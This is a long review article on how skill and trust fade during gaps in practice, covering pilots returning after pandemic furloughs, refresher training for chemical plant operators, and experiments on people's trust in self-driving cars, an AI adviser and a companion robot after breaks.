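US airline pilots must have made at least three take-offs and landings within the previous 90 days, either in their type of aircraft or in an approved simulator. Those who miss the limit must make three more under supervision, including a take-off with a simulated engine failure and a landing on instruments. Pilots in Bennett's survey also mentioned a 90-day limit. One first officer said that an airline with its own stricter limit lengthened it from 35 days to 45 during the pandemic.

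Many returning pilots did more than the minimum training. A British captain who had been on furlough for nine months had two days of simulator practice, then a regular six-monthly check and a flight. Another pilot, who had been away from work for 22 months, had four simulator sessions of four hours each, felt slow on the first flight and found it "all coming back" by the second day. Airlines can also pair returning pilots with a training captain for their first flights with passengers. But standards varied, and the pilot who gave the score of 1 did not get the four hours of simulator training that were due before the check.

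Retraining at American Airlines covered automation as well as flying. KTVZ, a US news outlet, described an instructor taking pilots through slides on programming the flight director computer while others flew scenarios in simulators nearby. Curtis Joens, a captain with about three decades at the airline, had studied before returning from a four-month absence. Joens said an instructor could not tell how long the absence had lasted. The short absence and preparation at home may both have helped.

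The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) doubted that ordinary training would be enough. In *Skills and Knowledge Degradation due to Lack of Recent Practice* (2021), it advised airlines to continue some training during furlough, much of it online, and to give periodic refreshers. It also advised them to explain new procedures as they arose, so that out-of-practice staff wouldn't have to learn them all just before returning. Airlines had trouble following this advice in full because simulator slots were scarce and some instructors had also lost practice.

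EASA expected pilots to forget the steps of a procedure faster than facts, especially in long procedures, but Lubold and colleagues found some of their clearest losses in factual knowledge of the automation. The disagreement is partly about labels, because a pilot who forgets to switch on the flight director has forgotten a step, but if the pilot then can't find the switch, that is a forgotten fact. EASA acknowledged that research on complex skills in aviation was limited and that it had borrowed some of its conclusions from medicine and the military.

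A rule that counts landings is a poor test of either kind of knowledge. In the FAA experiment, even pilots who had not flown an airliner for more than a year made a stable approach at the first attempt, so all of them would have passed a test based on landings alone. A supervisor watching the take-offs might have noticed a missing flight director, but the rule does not require a pilot to find a page in the computer, check a route or program a holding pattern. Three of the eight pilots who met the rule got the holding pattern wrong.

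The rule is still useful because it sends a pilot who has spent a year at home to a simulator, where relearning can begin, before they fly passengers again. Lubold and colleagues found that the recall of pilots who had been away improved over the seven scenarios of a single session.

Basing limits on what people forget also has a precedent. US private pilots can go almost two years without flying and still fly alone in good weather, but only six months if they want to fly on instruments. Casner and colleagues connect this difference to the early finding that mental skills need more frequent practice than hand skills. Airlines could apply the same reasoning by asking returning pilots to set up the cockpit, change a route and correct a wrong autopilot mode before an instructor reminds them how.

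*Training Considerations for Return to Operations*, from the International Federation of Air Line Pilots' Associations (IFALPA), sets a broader standard, calling for returning pilots to be "Qualified, Proficient, and Confident". Recent landings help establish that a pilot is qualified, but they do not show that the pilot can manage the automation. The FAA experiment also found pilots who remained confident after their knowledge had faded. IFALPA's later leaflet, *Supporting a Pilot's Return to Work*, extends the advice to prolonged absences in general and covers the psychological and physical difficulties of returning.

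Airlines also depend on the second pilot to catch what the first has forgotten. For *Back in the Saddle*, Glavan interviewed American Airlines pilots who had developed ways of telling crewmates that they were out of practice. In the FAA experiment, the pilots who recognized their mistake with the holding pattern said that in real life they would hope for a colleague to catch it. That is reasonable when one pilot returns from leave, but after a mass grounding the colleague may be rusty too. One British captain said that "everyone was rusty, from ground staff to ATC [air traffic control]".

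An airline can reduce this risk by giving the available flights to pilots who are already in practice. Another captain in Bennett's survey saw an airline do this and complained that most of the other pilots were sitting at home getting rustier. The captain said this would cause problems when traffic recovered and the airline needed all its pilots.

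## Refresher training for plant operators

Airlines put their pilots through regular simulator checks. The chemical industry has no comparable standard, according to *What should I do now?* (Vogel, Conein and colleagues, 2025). Plant operators can lose practice in much the same way as pilots. An automated plant mostly runs itself, and its operators maintain their routine skills by watching the screens and correcting small deviations every day. But they may go months or years without starting up the plant or handling an emergency, and then have to get it right the first time.

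Plant operators never stop using the automated system, but they can go a long time without carrying out a particular procedure. *Factors Influencing Attenuating Skill Decay in High-Risk Industries* (Klostermann, Conein and colleagues, 2022) reviews research on such rarely used skills and quotes a chemical plant operator who said that supervisors try to plan staffing so that "everyone does everything regularly". The operator added that someone may still be off work for a long period, "and then knowledge is lost".

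Start-ups are also when automation helps least. In August 2017, as plants on the US Gulf Coast prepared to restart after Hurricane Harvey, the federal board that investigates chemical accidents warned them to take special care. The board pointed out that many things happen at once during a restart and that operators run many normally automatic systems by hand (Kluge, Silbert and colleagues, 2019, *Retention of a standard operating procedure under the influence of social stress*).

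Accidents during rare procedures show how dangerous mistakes can be, but not necessarily that anyone had forgotten a skill. Klostermann and colleagues describe a refinery where workers preparing for an infrequent maintenance job closed only one valve. They missed the control system's indications of a leak, and the resulting fire burned an operator. The workers may have forgotten the right procedure or never learned it. The case for refresher training therefore depends mainly on experiments.

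### Two weeks away from a simulated plant

Many of these experiments come from Ruhr University Bochum in Germany, where psychologists use a computer simulation of a plant that separates waste water into fresh water and gas. In *Is there one best way to support skill retention?*, Frank and Kluge (2018) used this simulation to compare three kinds of refresher in three studies, each with 80 engineering students who had never run the plant.

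In week 1, the students had two hours to learn to start up the plant. They explored the simulation, practised with a manual and then made four attempts without help. Frank and Kluge measured each student's skill after training by their best attempt, and excluded 14 students who never produced enough gas.

In week 2 of each study, three of the four groups returned for about half an hour, and the control group did not return. The practice group started up the plant four times and could consult the manual. Students in the skill-test group read that a small town depended on them for its water, then had one attempt, alone with the experimenter. The third group did symbolic rehearsal, which means going through a task mentally or on paper without performing it. These students put the steps in order, looked for errors in a written procedure, labelled valves on a picture of the screen and marked their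 own answers.

In week 3, two weeks after training, everyone started up the plant without help. Frank and Kluge counted only the first attempt, before anyone could relearn the procedure. These studies measured how a real gap affected operating skill, but the gap was two weeks for the control group and only one week for those who had a refresher.

The three studies differed in the start-up procedure:

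- The fixed sequence had 13 steps, always in the same order.
- The contingent sequence added a decision. After the 13 steps, students had to check the temperatures of two heaters and choose between two sets of further steps.
- The parallel sequence added a second job. While working through the 13 steps, students had to watch another tank and adjust a valve and a heater when its level crossed a limit.

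In all three, students also had to report the level of one tank every 50 seconds, which tested whether they could keep monitoring the plant while busy. The table shows how the groups did on their first attempt in week 3, with mistakes as a percentage of all the mistakes a student could have made.

| Sequence | Measure | Practice | Skill test | Symbolic rehearsal | No refresher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
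| Fixed | Mistakes | 26% | 39% | 42% | 53% |
| Fixed | Gas produced (litres) | 207 | 135 | 113 | 83 |
| Contingent | Mistakes | 35% | 60% | 60% | 67% |
| Contingent | Gas produced (litres) | 106 | 160 | 1 | 19 |
| Parallel | Mistakes | 35% | 48% | 43% | 64% |
| Parallel | Gas produced (litres) | 294 | 159 | 157 | 44 |

Students without a refresher did far worse after two weeks than they had in training. On the fixed sequence, their mistakes rose from 11% to 53% and their output fell from 337 litres to 83. This loss is much larger than the pooled monthly rates for hands-on skills would predict. Part of the gap comes from comparing the best of four training attempts with a single first attempt after the break. Output also exaggerates forgetting, because students had only three or four minutes and collected gas only if they reached the final steps. Someone who hesitated too long could score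 zero while remembering most of the procedure.

These problems affect all the groups, so the comparison between them is more reliable. Across the three studies, students who had any refresher made significantly fewer mistakes than those who had none. Practice reduced mistakes more than the skill test did, and the skill test and symbolic rehearsal did not differ on this measure.

Frank and Kluge explain the benefit with a theory by the psychologists Robert and Elizabeth Bjork, who argue that people keep a learned skill in long-term memory but lose access to it as other memories compete. If that is right, a refresher only has to help operators recall the procedure, not relearn it, which would explain why half an hour can help so much.

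### Matching the refresher to the task

Frank and Kluge did not find the "testing effect", which would have led many psychologists to expect the skill test to do best. In research on learning from texts and word lists, people often remember more after testing themselves than after studying the material again, because the effort of recall strengthens the memory. Colleagues suggested that the effect is more likely with fixed material than with a plant whose state keeps changing. The comparison was also uneven, since the practice group had four attempts and a manual while the test group had one attempt.

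The refreshers' effect on output depended on the task. On the fixed sequence, the three refreshers did not differ reliably. On the contingent sequence, the skill test was clearly better than symbolic rehearsal. None of the 18 students who had rehearsed on paper produced more than about 11 litres, although all had produced at least 100 in training. On the parallel sequence, practice was clearly better than the skill test for both output and tank monitoring.

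Frank and Kluge attribute this to the different demands of the tasks. The contingent sequence has the most steps to remember, so a test that forces people to recall them is useful. The parallel sequence requires people to divide their attention between two jobs, which they can practise only by doing both at once. A student can put 13 steps in order on a worksheet, but can't use it to practise noticing that a tank has filled up while opening a valve elsewhere.

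The explanation is plausible, but it rests on comparing three separate experiments with about 20 people in each group. The contingent results are particularly hard to interpret because the test group produced more gas on average than the practice group but made many more mistakes, and output in both groups ranged from nothing to several hundred litres. The practice groups made the fewest mistakes on average on all three tasks, which favours practice if avoiding mistakes is the priority.

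Frank and Kluge conclude that a skill test may be the most worthwhile refresher because it takes less time. In their experiments, however, the test took about 30 minutes, as long as the other refreshers, and the experimenter had to test students one at a time, while the practice groups worked four at a time. A plant could probably shorten the test, since a start-up lasts only a few minutes, but nobody has shown that a shorter test would work as well.

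An earlier comparison suggests that people can remember a procedure and still lose some of their ability to carry it out. In *Counteracting skill decay*, Kluge and Frank (2014) tested four refreshers on the same kind of start-up, in two experiments with 68 people each. In the first, people either practised the skill or demonstrated it under test conditions. Both refreshers preserved the skill, but the demonstration group had a higher mental workload. In the second, people either did symbolic rehearsal or took a test of their knowledge of the procedure. Both groups retained the knowledge but lost a moderate amount of skill.

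A written quiz can falsely reassure a plant manager, because an operator who lists every step correctly may still be too slow, or set a valve wrongly, during an actual startup.

### Starting up while others watch

During a real restart, operators also know that managers want production back as soon as possible. Kluge, Silbert and colleagues tested whether this kind of social pressure impairs the performance of operators who are out of practice. They taught 80 engineering students the fixed sequence, gave half of them a practice refresher a week later and tested everyone two weeks after training. The analysis included 76 of the students.

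Just before the final test, half the students went through a standard laboratory procedure for inducing stress. They did a mock job interview and counted backwards in steps of 17, on camera, in front of a man and a woman in white coats who gave no encouragement. The others gave a similar talk and did sums without an audience or a camera. Saliva samples showed that the stress hormone cortisol rose only in the first group.

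| | Gas on first attempt (litres) | Tank reports made, out of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Refresher, no stress | 257 | 3.0 |
| Refresher, stress | 276 | 2.4 |
| No refresher, no stress | 127 | 2.1 |
| No refresher, stress | 150 | 1.6 |

Stress did not reduce the amount of gas students produced, but stressed students more often forgot to report the tank level. Kluge and colleagues suggest that people under stress concentrate on their main task and neglect secondary ones. In a plant, an operator could complete the start-up but miss a tank that is about to overflow.

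The refresher had a larger effect than stress on both measures. Stressed students who had practised made more tank reports than relaxed students who had not. The researchers had hoped the refresher would also make students less sensitive to stress, but it didn't. The experiment may understate the effect of real pressure, because the stressful part ended before the start-up began.

Everyone then tried again, and by the third attempt the groups no longer differed significantly in output, which fits the rapid relearning found in other studies. A plant could take advantage of this by letting operators rehearse on a simulator the day before a restart, but an operator facing an unexpected emergency would have to respond without that practice.

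### Two trials in the chemical industry

*Durch Auffrischung zum Kompetenzerhalt!* (Vogel, Gabriel and Kluge, 2025) describes in full two trials that took this research out of the laboratory and into German companies. Only one trial had a control group.

The first trial took place at Merck, a chemical and pharmaceutical company, with second-year trainee chemical technicians. They used virtual-reality headsets to learn to run a reactor that makes butyllithium, a reactive compound. In one level of the training, they had two minutes to stop an overheating container from exploding. Some of the trainees repeated that level as a refresher about three and a half weeks later. Six weeks after the original training, the 24 remaining trainees took a test, 11 with the refresher and 13 without it.

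The refreshed trainees dealt with the emergency in an average of 16 seconds, compared with 38 for the control group. They also finished the whole level in about 10 minutes rather than 16. The difference in emergency times is less certain than it looks, because it was statistically significant only in a one-sided test, which checked only for improvement. Times in the control group also varied so widely that a few very slow trainees may account for much of the difference.

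The refresher had no significant effect on errors or on scores in a written knowledge test. On a later level, which the refresher had not covered, both groups were faster than they had been six weeks earlier, so they had not lost any speed that a refresher could restore. The trainees had also practised the same emergency that the researchers used as the test. They may have remembered the solution, which would help much less with an emergency they had not seen before.

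The second trial, at the chemicals company Covestro, involved 45 technicians and engineers. Six months earlier, they had taken a course on teamwork and safety that covered habits such as repeating instructions back and checking a colleague's work. The refresher was a box of card games and discussion exercises, which teams used in three half-hour sessions during their shifts. In one game, players secretly dropped a black or white counter into a bag to show whether they had ever made a particular mistake, such as not holding a handrail.

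Vogel and colleagues had planned to compare these workers with a group that received the box two weeks later, but shift schedules made this impossible. They also had to drop a test planned for immediately after the original course, so they could not measure how much the workers had forgotten in six months.

Average scores hardly changed after the sessions. The workers reported using the teamwork habits about as often as before, and their average on a test of safety decisions went from 2.36 to 2.35 out of 4. Vogel and colleagues take the stable scores as a sign that the box prevented skill decay, but admit that they can't establish this. The scores could have stayed the same without it. Many workers left questions blank, so most analyses cover fewer than 30 of the 45. The gaps between sessions also varied, from a few days to more than two months.

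*What should I do now?* reports in its abstract that the virtual-reality refresher led to fewer errors and that the team exercise increased teamwork behaviours and awareness, but the statistics in the German report support neither claim. The trials give some evidence that a refresher can speed up an emergency response after a few weeks, but no good evidence yet about refreshing teamwork. They also showed that a company can fit refreshers into shift work, which matters if operators are to do them regularly.

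### From two weeks to a year

Students who learned a start-up procedure two weeks ago do not represent operators who learned it years ago well. Frank and Kluge acknowledge that their findings do not carry over to gaps of months or years. Operators may lose so much skill over a longer gap that a half-hour refresher is no longer enough to restore it.

Klostermann and colleagues reviewed 58 documents published between 1972 and 2019, mostly on industrial plants and the military, with gaps in practice of up to three years. They concluded that any refresher is better than none. In a 2022 statement from Ruhr University Bochum, Klostermann said that "minor interventions that are not very elaborate can be very helpful".

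The evidence is weaker than the range of gaps suggests. The gaps averaged 17 weeks with a standard deviation of 28, so most were fairly short and a few very long ones raised the average. Only 62% of the documents involved experiments. The researchers mapped the literature rather than pooling its results, so they give no estimate of how much a refresher helps after a year.

Some studies complicate the conclusion that any refresher is better than none. In one, people who watched a video of good and bad performance during a period without practice lost as much skill as those who did not, although they coped better with a new situation. In another, operators lost the most skill at the simple, standardized task they knew best, even though they had practised it as a refresher. The conclusion is still a reasonable working assumption, but a plant can't rely on a particular refresher without testing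 its operators afterwards.

The review suggests that long service slows forgetting but doesn't prevent it, as the pilots who had been away from airliners also show. It also suggests that novices gain more from hands-on practice, while experienced people can gain more from thinking through how the parts of a system affect one another. The Bochum results may therefore overstate the advantage of practice for veteran operators, who have already performed the steps many times and may need only a reminder.

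Even if refreshers work after long gaps, a plant still has to decide when to give them. A fixed annual course is easy to organize, but some operators will need it sooner and others will hardly need it. Researchers have tried to predict when each person's skill will fall below an acceptable level by applying mathematical models of learning and forgetting to their past scores.

Suppose an operator scores 95 out of 100 after training, the plant requires at least 80, and the model estimates that the operator loses 5% of their current score each month. The score will fall to 80 after about 3.4 months, so the refresher should come at around three months. If it restores the score to 95 and slows the loss to 3% a month, the next one won't be needed for more than five months. The plant can use each new test result to correct the model's estimate for that operator.

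Armed forces have a strong interest in such schedules. In 2022, NATO's leaders agreed to keep a larger pool of troops at high readiness, which means maintaining skills that people may not use until a crisis. This need isn't evidence that scheduling models work. Researchers working with Dutch Chinook helicopter pilots, for example, are still trying to turn simulator recordings into useful scores for each manoeuvre, which a model would need before it could predict anything.

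Most models of forgetting also come from laboratory tasks that people learn and perform in seconds or minutes, with nothing else to do. A plant operator learns a start-up over hours or days and then spends months on other work that may interfere with the memory. The Bochum experiments tested people after only one length of gap, so they can't show how forgetting progresses over time. Researchers would need to test operators after several gaps, including some longer than a year, to work out when a similar operator who last started up a plant a year ago should have a refresher.

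## Drivers' trust in a self-driving car after a week away

Trust, as well as skill, can change during an interaction gap. In a driving experiment, Hunter and colleagues, from Purdue University and the Honda Research Institute, measured drivers' trust before and after a one-week gap, so their results show how it changed during the gap itself.

### Two sessions in a simulator

Participants supervised a simulated car that steered, accelerated and braked by itself on city streets. Like the hire car, it had Level 2 automation, which means the driver still has to watch the road. Participants could intervene by braking to a complete stop, after which the car carried on. The simulator was replaying a recorded drive.

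Each session lasted about 45 minutes and consisted of a short tutorial and four drives of about seven minutes. Every drive had ten junctions where the car had to stop. The car always stopped, but at some junctions it slowed down early and stopped smoothly, while at others it started to brake less than 25 metres from the crossing and stopped abruptly. It braked smoothly at all ten junctions on one drive, at eight on two drives and at six on the other, so it braked late at 8 of the 40 junctions in a session. The drive with no late braking was always in sunshine, and the drive with the most was always in fog and snow.

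After the tutorial and after each drive, participants rated 12 statements from 1 to 7, such as "The self-driving car is reliable." Jian, Bisantz and Drury published the original questionnaire in 2000. The researchers asked participants to rate their trust based on all the drives so far, not just the latest, and averaged the 12 ratings into one score. Participants completed the questionnaire again when they returned a week later.

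The analysis covers 25 of the 38 participants. Of the other 13, two did not come back, three had problems with the instructions, and eight experienced simulator glitches that might have affected their trust.

Hunter and colleagues calculated how much each person's trust changed during session one, from the end of the tutorial to the end of the fourth drive, and then from the end of that drive to the return a week later. They predicted that the two changes would go in opposite directions, an idea inspired by the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus's forgetting curve, which describes how memories fade over time.

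The results fitted the prediction. The change in trust during session one and the change over the following week had a correlation of −0.57, where −1 would mean perfectly opposed and 0 unrelated. With only 25 people, the 95% interval was wide, from −0.79 to −0.23. Trust rose during session one for 17 people, and 12 of them lost some of it over the week. It fell for seven people, and six of them regained some. In all, trust reversed direction as predicted for 18 of the 25.

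Hunter and colleagues conclude that people forget some of the trust or distrust they have gained, and drift back towards their first impression of the car or even their general disposition to trust. The experiment couldn't separate the two, because the researchers compared people's scores with those after the tutorial, when participants had already watched the car handle eight junctions.

The correlation also does not mean that a week away made people less trusting overall. On the single item about trusting the car, eight people gave higher ratings after the gap, six gave lower ones and 11 did not change theirs.

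### What changed on each item

The researchers also repeated the analysis for each of the 12 items. In the table, a correlation marked "moderate" lies between −0.33 and −0.67.

| How people rated the car | Correlation between the two changes | Ratings after the week, compared with the end of session one |
|---|---|---|
| Suspicious | −0.80 | 84% the same or more suspicious |
| Wary of it | −0.61 | 76% the same or warier |
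| Familiar | −0.57 | 88% the same or less familiar |
| Reliable | −0.55 | 7 people higher, 5 lower, 13 the same |
| Trusted | −0.52 | 8 higher, 6 lower, 11 the same |
| Having integrity | −0.52 | 9 higher, 7 lower, 9 the same |
| Confident in it | Moderate | 80% the same or more confident |
| Secure | Moderate | 60% the same |
| Dependable | Not significant | 60% the same |
| Harmful | Not significant | 80% the same or more harmful |
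| Underhanded | Not significant | 88% the same or more underhanded |
| Deceptive | −0.09, not significant | 92% the same or more deceptive |

Familiarity changed most like an ordinary memory. Almost everyone felt at least as familiar with the car by the end of session one as they had after the tutorial, and only three people felt more familiar with it after a week away.

Hunter and colleagues infer from the last three rows that a week away rarely reduces the impression that a car is deceptive or harmful. The percentages combine people who did not change their rating with people who raised it, which weakens this inference. A car that brakes late may seem clumsy, but few people are likely to call it deceptive. Anyone who gave the car the lowest possible rating for deceptiveness at the end of session one could only repeat or raise that rating a week later. The 92% could therefore consist mostly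 of people who never thought the car was deceptive.

The same problem explains how people could seem both more suspicious and more confident. Most were at least as suspicious as before, and most were at least as confident, which can easily happen if many of them gave the same answers both times.

Averaging all 12 items into one score is also questionable. Hunter and colleagues follow Jian's team in treating trust and distrust as opposites. *Psychometric properties of the Chinese version*, which tested a translation of the questionnaire on two samples of 310 and 508 adults, found that treating trust and distrust as separate factors fitted the answers best. The Army Research Laboratory (2024), a US military research body, has also used two factors to re-analyse data on trust in machines. If trust and distrust are distinct, a returning driver could become less trusting without becoming more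 distrustful, and the average would not show which had changed.

### How random error can look like forgetting

A more serious problem with the main result is that random error in the questionnaire would produce a negative correlation even if nobody forgot anything.

A driver whose real trust stays at 5 throughout might score 5.0 after the tutorial, 5.4 after the last drive because of a good mood, and 5.0 again a week later. The driver would appear to have gained 0.4 points of trust during the session and lost them over the week. If a bad mood had instead lowered the score after the last drive to 4.6, the driver would appear to have lost trust and then regained it.

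This happens because both calculations use the score from the end of session one. The first change is that score minus the tutorial score, and the second is the return score minus that same score. If the session-one score is too high by chance, the first change will be too large and the second too small.

To calculate the size of the effect, let *e* be the variance (the square of the standard deviation) of the random error in each score. Let *v* be the variance of people's real changes in trust during session one, which is large if some people gained a lot of trust and others lost a lot. The calculation assumes that nobody's trust really changes over the gap and that errors on different occasions are unrelated.

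- The measured change in session one contains the real change and the errors in two scores, so its variance is *v* + 2*e*.
- The measured change over the gap contains only the errors in two scores, so its variance is 2*e*.
- The two changes share one error with opposite signs, so their covariance is −*e*.

The correlation is the covariance divided by the two standard deviations:

*r* = −*e* / √((*v* + 2*e*) · 2*e*)

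| Variance of real changes in session one | Share of the measured variance that is real | Correlation from error alone |
|---|---|---|
| *v* = 0 | 0% | −0.50 |
| *v* = 2*e* | 50% | −0.35 |
| *v* = 10*e* | 83% | −0.20 |

The first two values lie well inside the interval that Hunter and colleagues report, and the third lies just outside it. So error alone is a possible explanation unless *v* is more than about 7.5 times *e*. At that ratio, real changes make up nearly 80% of the variance in the session-one changes.

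That standard is demanding even for a good questionnaire. Suppose people's trust scores have a standard deviation of one point and only a tenth of the variance is error. Then *e* is 0.1, and *v* would have to be about 0.75. People's real changes in trust during the 45 minutes in the simulator would therefore need a standard deviation of almost 0.9 points, nearly as large as that of the scores themselves.

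The conclusion therefore depends on how reliably the questionnaire gives the same score on two occasions when trust has not changed. Averaging 12 answers removes some error, but a passing mood can affect all 12. Checking that people answer similar items similarly in one sitting wouldn't detect the effect of mood.

In *Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'?*, Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues investigated whether the questionnaire itself could bias people's answers. A bias that raised every score by half a point would do less harm than random error, because it wouldn't change the difference between two scores.

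The count of 18 people out of 25 is also less impressive than it seems. If people were equally likely to move in either direction, 12 or 13 would reverse by chance. But about 16 or 17 would reverse if error accounted for all the differences between people and the scores followed a bell curve.

Hunter and colleagues report a slope of −0.57 for the line through their data and take this to mean that trust changes more during the session than over the gap. But a slope equals a correlation only when both sets of changes are equally spread out, so people's scores must have varied about as much over the quiet week as during the drives. If trust stayed still over the gap, the drives must have affected everyone about equally (*v* close to zero), and error would produce a correlation of about −0.50. If the drives did affect people differently, something else must have moved their scores during the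 week, possibly forgetting, their mood on the day or something they had read.

The best evidence for a real reversal is the item about suspicion. Its correlation of −0.80 is stronger than the −0.50 that error can produce when all the scores are equally noisy, and with 25 people its confidence interval is roughly −0.59 to −0.91. However, it is the most extreme of 12 results, and Hunter and colleagues link it to seven people whose suspicion changed drastically during session one.

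These seven may also have been reacting to their last drive, even though the researchers had asked them to consider all the drives. The order of the drives varied, so some people finished session one in the fog with a car that braked late at four junctions out of ten. A reaction like that could fade over a week or within minutes.

### Experiments that would settle it

Hunter and colleagues could make a first check without collecting new data. They could use six of the items to calculate each person's change during session one and the other six to calculate the change over the gap. An error in one item would no longer affect both changes, but a passing mood still could, because it could affect answers in both halves of the questionnaire.

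To reduce the effect of mood, a new experiment could ask people to fill in the questionnaire twice after the last drive, perhaps half an hour apart. The researchers would use the first answers to measure the change in trust during the session, and the second as the baseline for measuring change over the break. A momentary reaction to the final drive would then affect only the first answers, though a mood that lasted all afternoon would still affect both.

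Varying the length of the gap would also help, because forgetting should have a larger effect after a month than after ten minutes, while ordinary error would produce the same correlation after both.

The most convincing study would randomly assign half its participants to supervise a car that always brakes smoothly in their first session, and half to supervise one that often brakes late. Suppose the first group's average trust rises from 4 to 5.5 and the second group's falls from 4 to 3, a difference of 2.5 points. If the averages a week later are 5 and 3.5, the difference has shrunk to 1.5 points, and people have lost 40% of the effect of their experience. Random errors mostly cancel out in group averages, so they would not create this pattern. A third group would keep driving during the week, for comparison.

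### An AI adviser after two days

An experiment with an AI adviser came close to this design. In *Second Chance for a First Impression?* (2021), Tolmeijer, Gadiraju and colleagues asked 201 people to search a website for houses that met a list of requirements. Participants could look through 12 houses themselves or ask the adviser for a suggestion. They did two searches in each of three sessions, with two days between sessions. The researchers randomly decided whether the adviser's suggestions would be right or wrong in each session.

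Tolmeijer and colleagues used the same 12-item questionnaire as Hunter and colleagues, but only at the end of each session. Averaged over all three sessions, trust was higher among people who received good advice only in the first session than among those who received it only in the last. They see this as evidence that first impressions matter. They also found that trust could recover after a bad first session if the adviser was right in the next two.

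The records of who asked for advice cover the two-day gap, but they measure reliance rather than trust. When people returned, they had to decide whether to ask the adviser before they could see how good it was that day. The table combines the four groups that had good advice in session one and the four that had bad advice.

| People who asked the adviser for help | Good advice in session one (101 people) | Bad advice in session one (100 people) |
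|---|---|---|
| First search, session one | 72 | 66 |
| Second search, session one | 65 | 50 |
| First search, session two, two days later | 74 | 59 |

Sixteen fewer people asked for help after seeing a wrong suggestion (right-hand column). After two days away, the number asking rose by nine, but it also rose by nine among people who had received good advice. The increase therefore may not mean that people forgot their distrust. They may be more willing to ask for help at the start of a session, whatever happened in the last one.

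The difference between the two columns was about as large after the two-day gap as before it, so there is no sign here that the gap weakened the effect of the first session, though two days is short. The groups also differed slightly on their first search, before they could judge the adviser, so part of the later difference may be due to chance.

Tolmeijer and colleagues also tested whether a general tendency to trust other people affected trust in the adviser over the three sessions, and found no significant effect. This gives little support to the idea that people's trust returns to their general disposition between uses, although trusting people and trusting machines may be different tendencies.

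### Cars that people learned to trust

Hartwich, Witzlack and colleagues (2019), in *The first impression counts*, studied a longer gap. They first tested 20 drivers aged 25 to 45 and 20 aged 65 to 85 in a simulated car that needed no supervision. In both age groups, trust rose after the first drive and stayed at the new level after the second. The younger drivers later rode in a real automated car on a test track. According to Hunter and colleagues, this was eight weeks later, and neither car had made any mistakes.

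The younger drivers' trust had not fallen significantly when they arrived at the track. If they had lost more than half of the trust they gained, the group average should have dropped, and random error cannot easily hide a drop in an average. The result therefore fits poorly with the theory that people's trust drifts back to its starting level.

This result is not decisive, because the group had at most 20 people and might have been too small to reveal a moderate drop in trust. The vehicle had also changed, although Hartwich and colleagues expected the track's greater realism to make people more cautious, if anything.

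The findings of both experiments may be correct. A person who has only seen a car drive perfectly has a simple impression to remember. In Hunter's simulator, the car handled some junctions better than others, so a person's impression a week later may depend on which junctions they remember. To test this, researchers would need to compare trust in a perfect and an imperfect car over the same gap.

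Most earlier studies of repeated use can't show how trust changes during a break, because they didn't measure it when drivers returned. Hunter and colleagues describe one in which Beggiato's team had people drive with adaptive cruise control ten times over two months. Their trust rose quickly and levelled off after about the fifth drive. When researchers measure trust before and after each of several simulator drives, it seems to fall slightly over the first breaks of a day or two and less over later ones. If so, someone who has used a self-driving car a few times may lose less trust during a break than someone who has used it once.

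*The dynamic nature of trust* (2023), a review of research on robots, describes a similar shortage of measurements. Many experiments treat trust as fixed, although it develops, breaks down and recovers over time.

### Gains that faded and losses that lasted

Walker, Boelhouwer and colleagues (2018), in *Changes in Trust after Driving Level 2 Automated Cars*, measured a much larger group's trust before and after a gap. The 106 participants worked for the Dutch ministry responsible for roads and had never been in a Level 2 car. In one day, they drove for about 20 minutes on public roads and rode as passengers, using two cars from Tesla, Mercedes or Volvo. An expert sat beside the driver and explained what each car could do.

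Participants rated from 1 to 5 how much they trusted a self-driving car to handle 12 situations without their help. They did this before the drive, immediately after it and two weeks later. The table shows the seven situations in which trust clearly changed after the drive, and one, driving behind a motorbike, in which it changed only later.

| Situation | Before driving | Right after | Two weeks later |
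|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping lane and distance on a motorway | 4.21 | 4.62 | 4.43 |
| Car in front brakes hard | 3.49 | 4.04 | 3.87 |
| Heavy rain | 2.96 | 2.57 | 2.71 |
| Deer crosses the motorway | 2.69 | 2.20 | 2.08 |
| Lane ends and the car must merge | 2.93 | 2.23 | 2.24 |
| Curve on a motorway | 3.63 | 2.81 | 2.52 |
| Driving at night | 3.61 | 3.28 | 3.26 |
| Following a motorbike | 3.50 | 3.43 | 3.15 |

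Drivers lost some of the trust they had gained. Two weeks later, just under half of the increase in trust for lane-keeping had disappeared, as had just under a third of the increase for hard braking. But they mostly kept the distrust they had developed. Only the rating for heavy rain moved noticeably back towards its starting level, while the ratings for curves and deer kept falling.

This pattern differs from the one Hunter and colleagues describe, in which distrust also faded. The difference may come from the questions the studies asked. Unease after a jerky ride can fade within a week, but most of Walker's drivers had seen the car drift out of its lane on a bend, and there is no reason for that knowledge to become less worrying with time.

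Trust changed little over the two weeks, and Walker and colleagues concluded that the effect of the drive was fairly stable. They used a strict statistical threshold because they were testing 12 situations, and only the fall in trust for motorbikes met it. They suggest that people may have needed time to think about motorbikes. Participants from the same ministry may also have discussed the drive with each other, since different groups had driven on different days.

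A group that filled in the questionnaires without driving would have helped to rule out such influences. The averages also exclude another 60 people who missed at least one questionnaire and may have felt differently about the cars. Even so, the averages are better evidence about a gap than the correlation from 25 people, because random error affects them much less. They suggest that a driver returning to a hire car after two weeks may be slightly less impressed by its strengths but still as wary of its weaknesses as before.

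This combination would be fairly safe for the hire company. Forgetting their distrust would be more dangerous, because drivers might again rely on the car to take a bend it had failed to take before.

### A faulty robot, and a year between drives

Rossi, Dautenhahn and colleagues, in *Evaluating people's perceptions of trust in a robot*, also looked at whether distrust lasts. Six people visited a house with a robot companion twice a week for three weeks. The robot made serious errors, such as revealing their personal information to a visitor and apparently leaving the gas on. Three people experienced these errors on the first day and the other three on the last day. At the end, everyone faced a simulated fire in the garage and chose who should deal with it.

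None of the three people who had seen the early errors trusted the robot with the fire, although it had behaved perfectly since the first day. Of the three who had just seen the errors, two trusted it and the third chose to work with it. If distrust faded quickly, the people who had seen the errors more than two weeks earlier should have trusted the robot more. With three people in each group, this is little more than an anecdote. The researchers also gave questionnaires only at the start and end of the three weeks, so they did not measure what happened between visits.

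*Long-Term One-Year Stability of Discomfort Perception in Automated Driving* (Beggiato, Hollander and colleagues, 2026) has the longest gap between sessions in automated driving research. The researchers measured discomfort, which is related to trust but not the same. Twenty-eight people sat in a simulated car that drove itself through a city and came up behind a slow truck, and they squeezed a lever whenever they felt uncomfortable. They repeated the session a year later.

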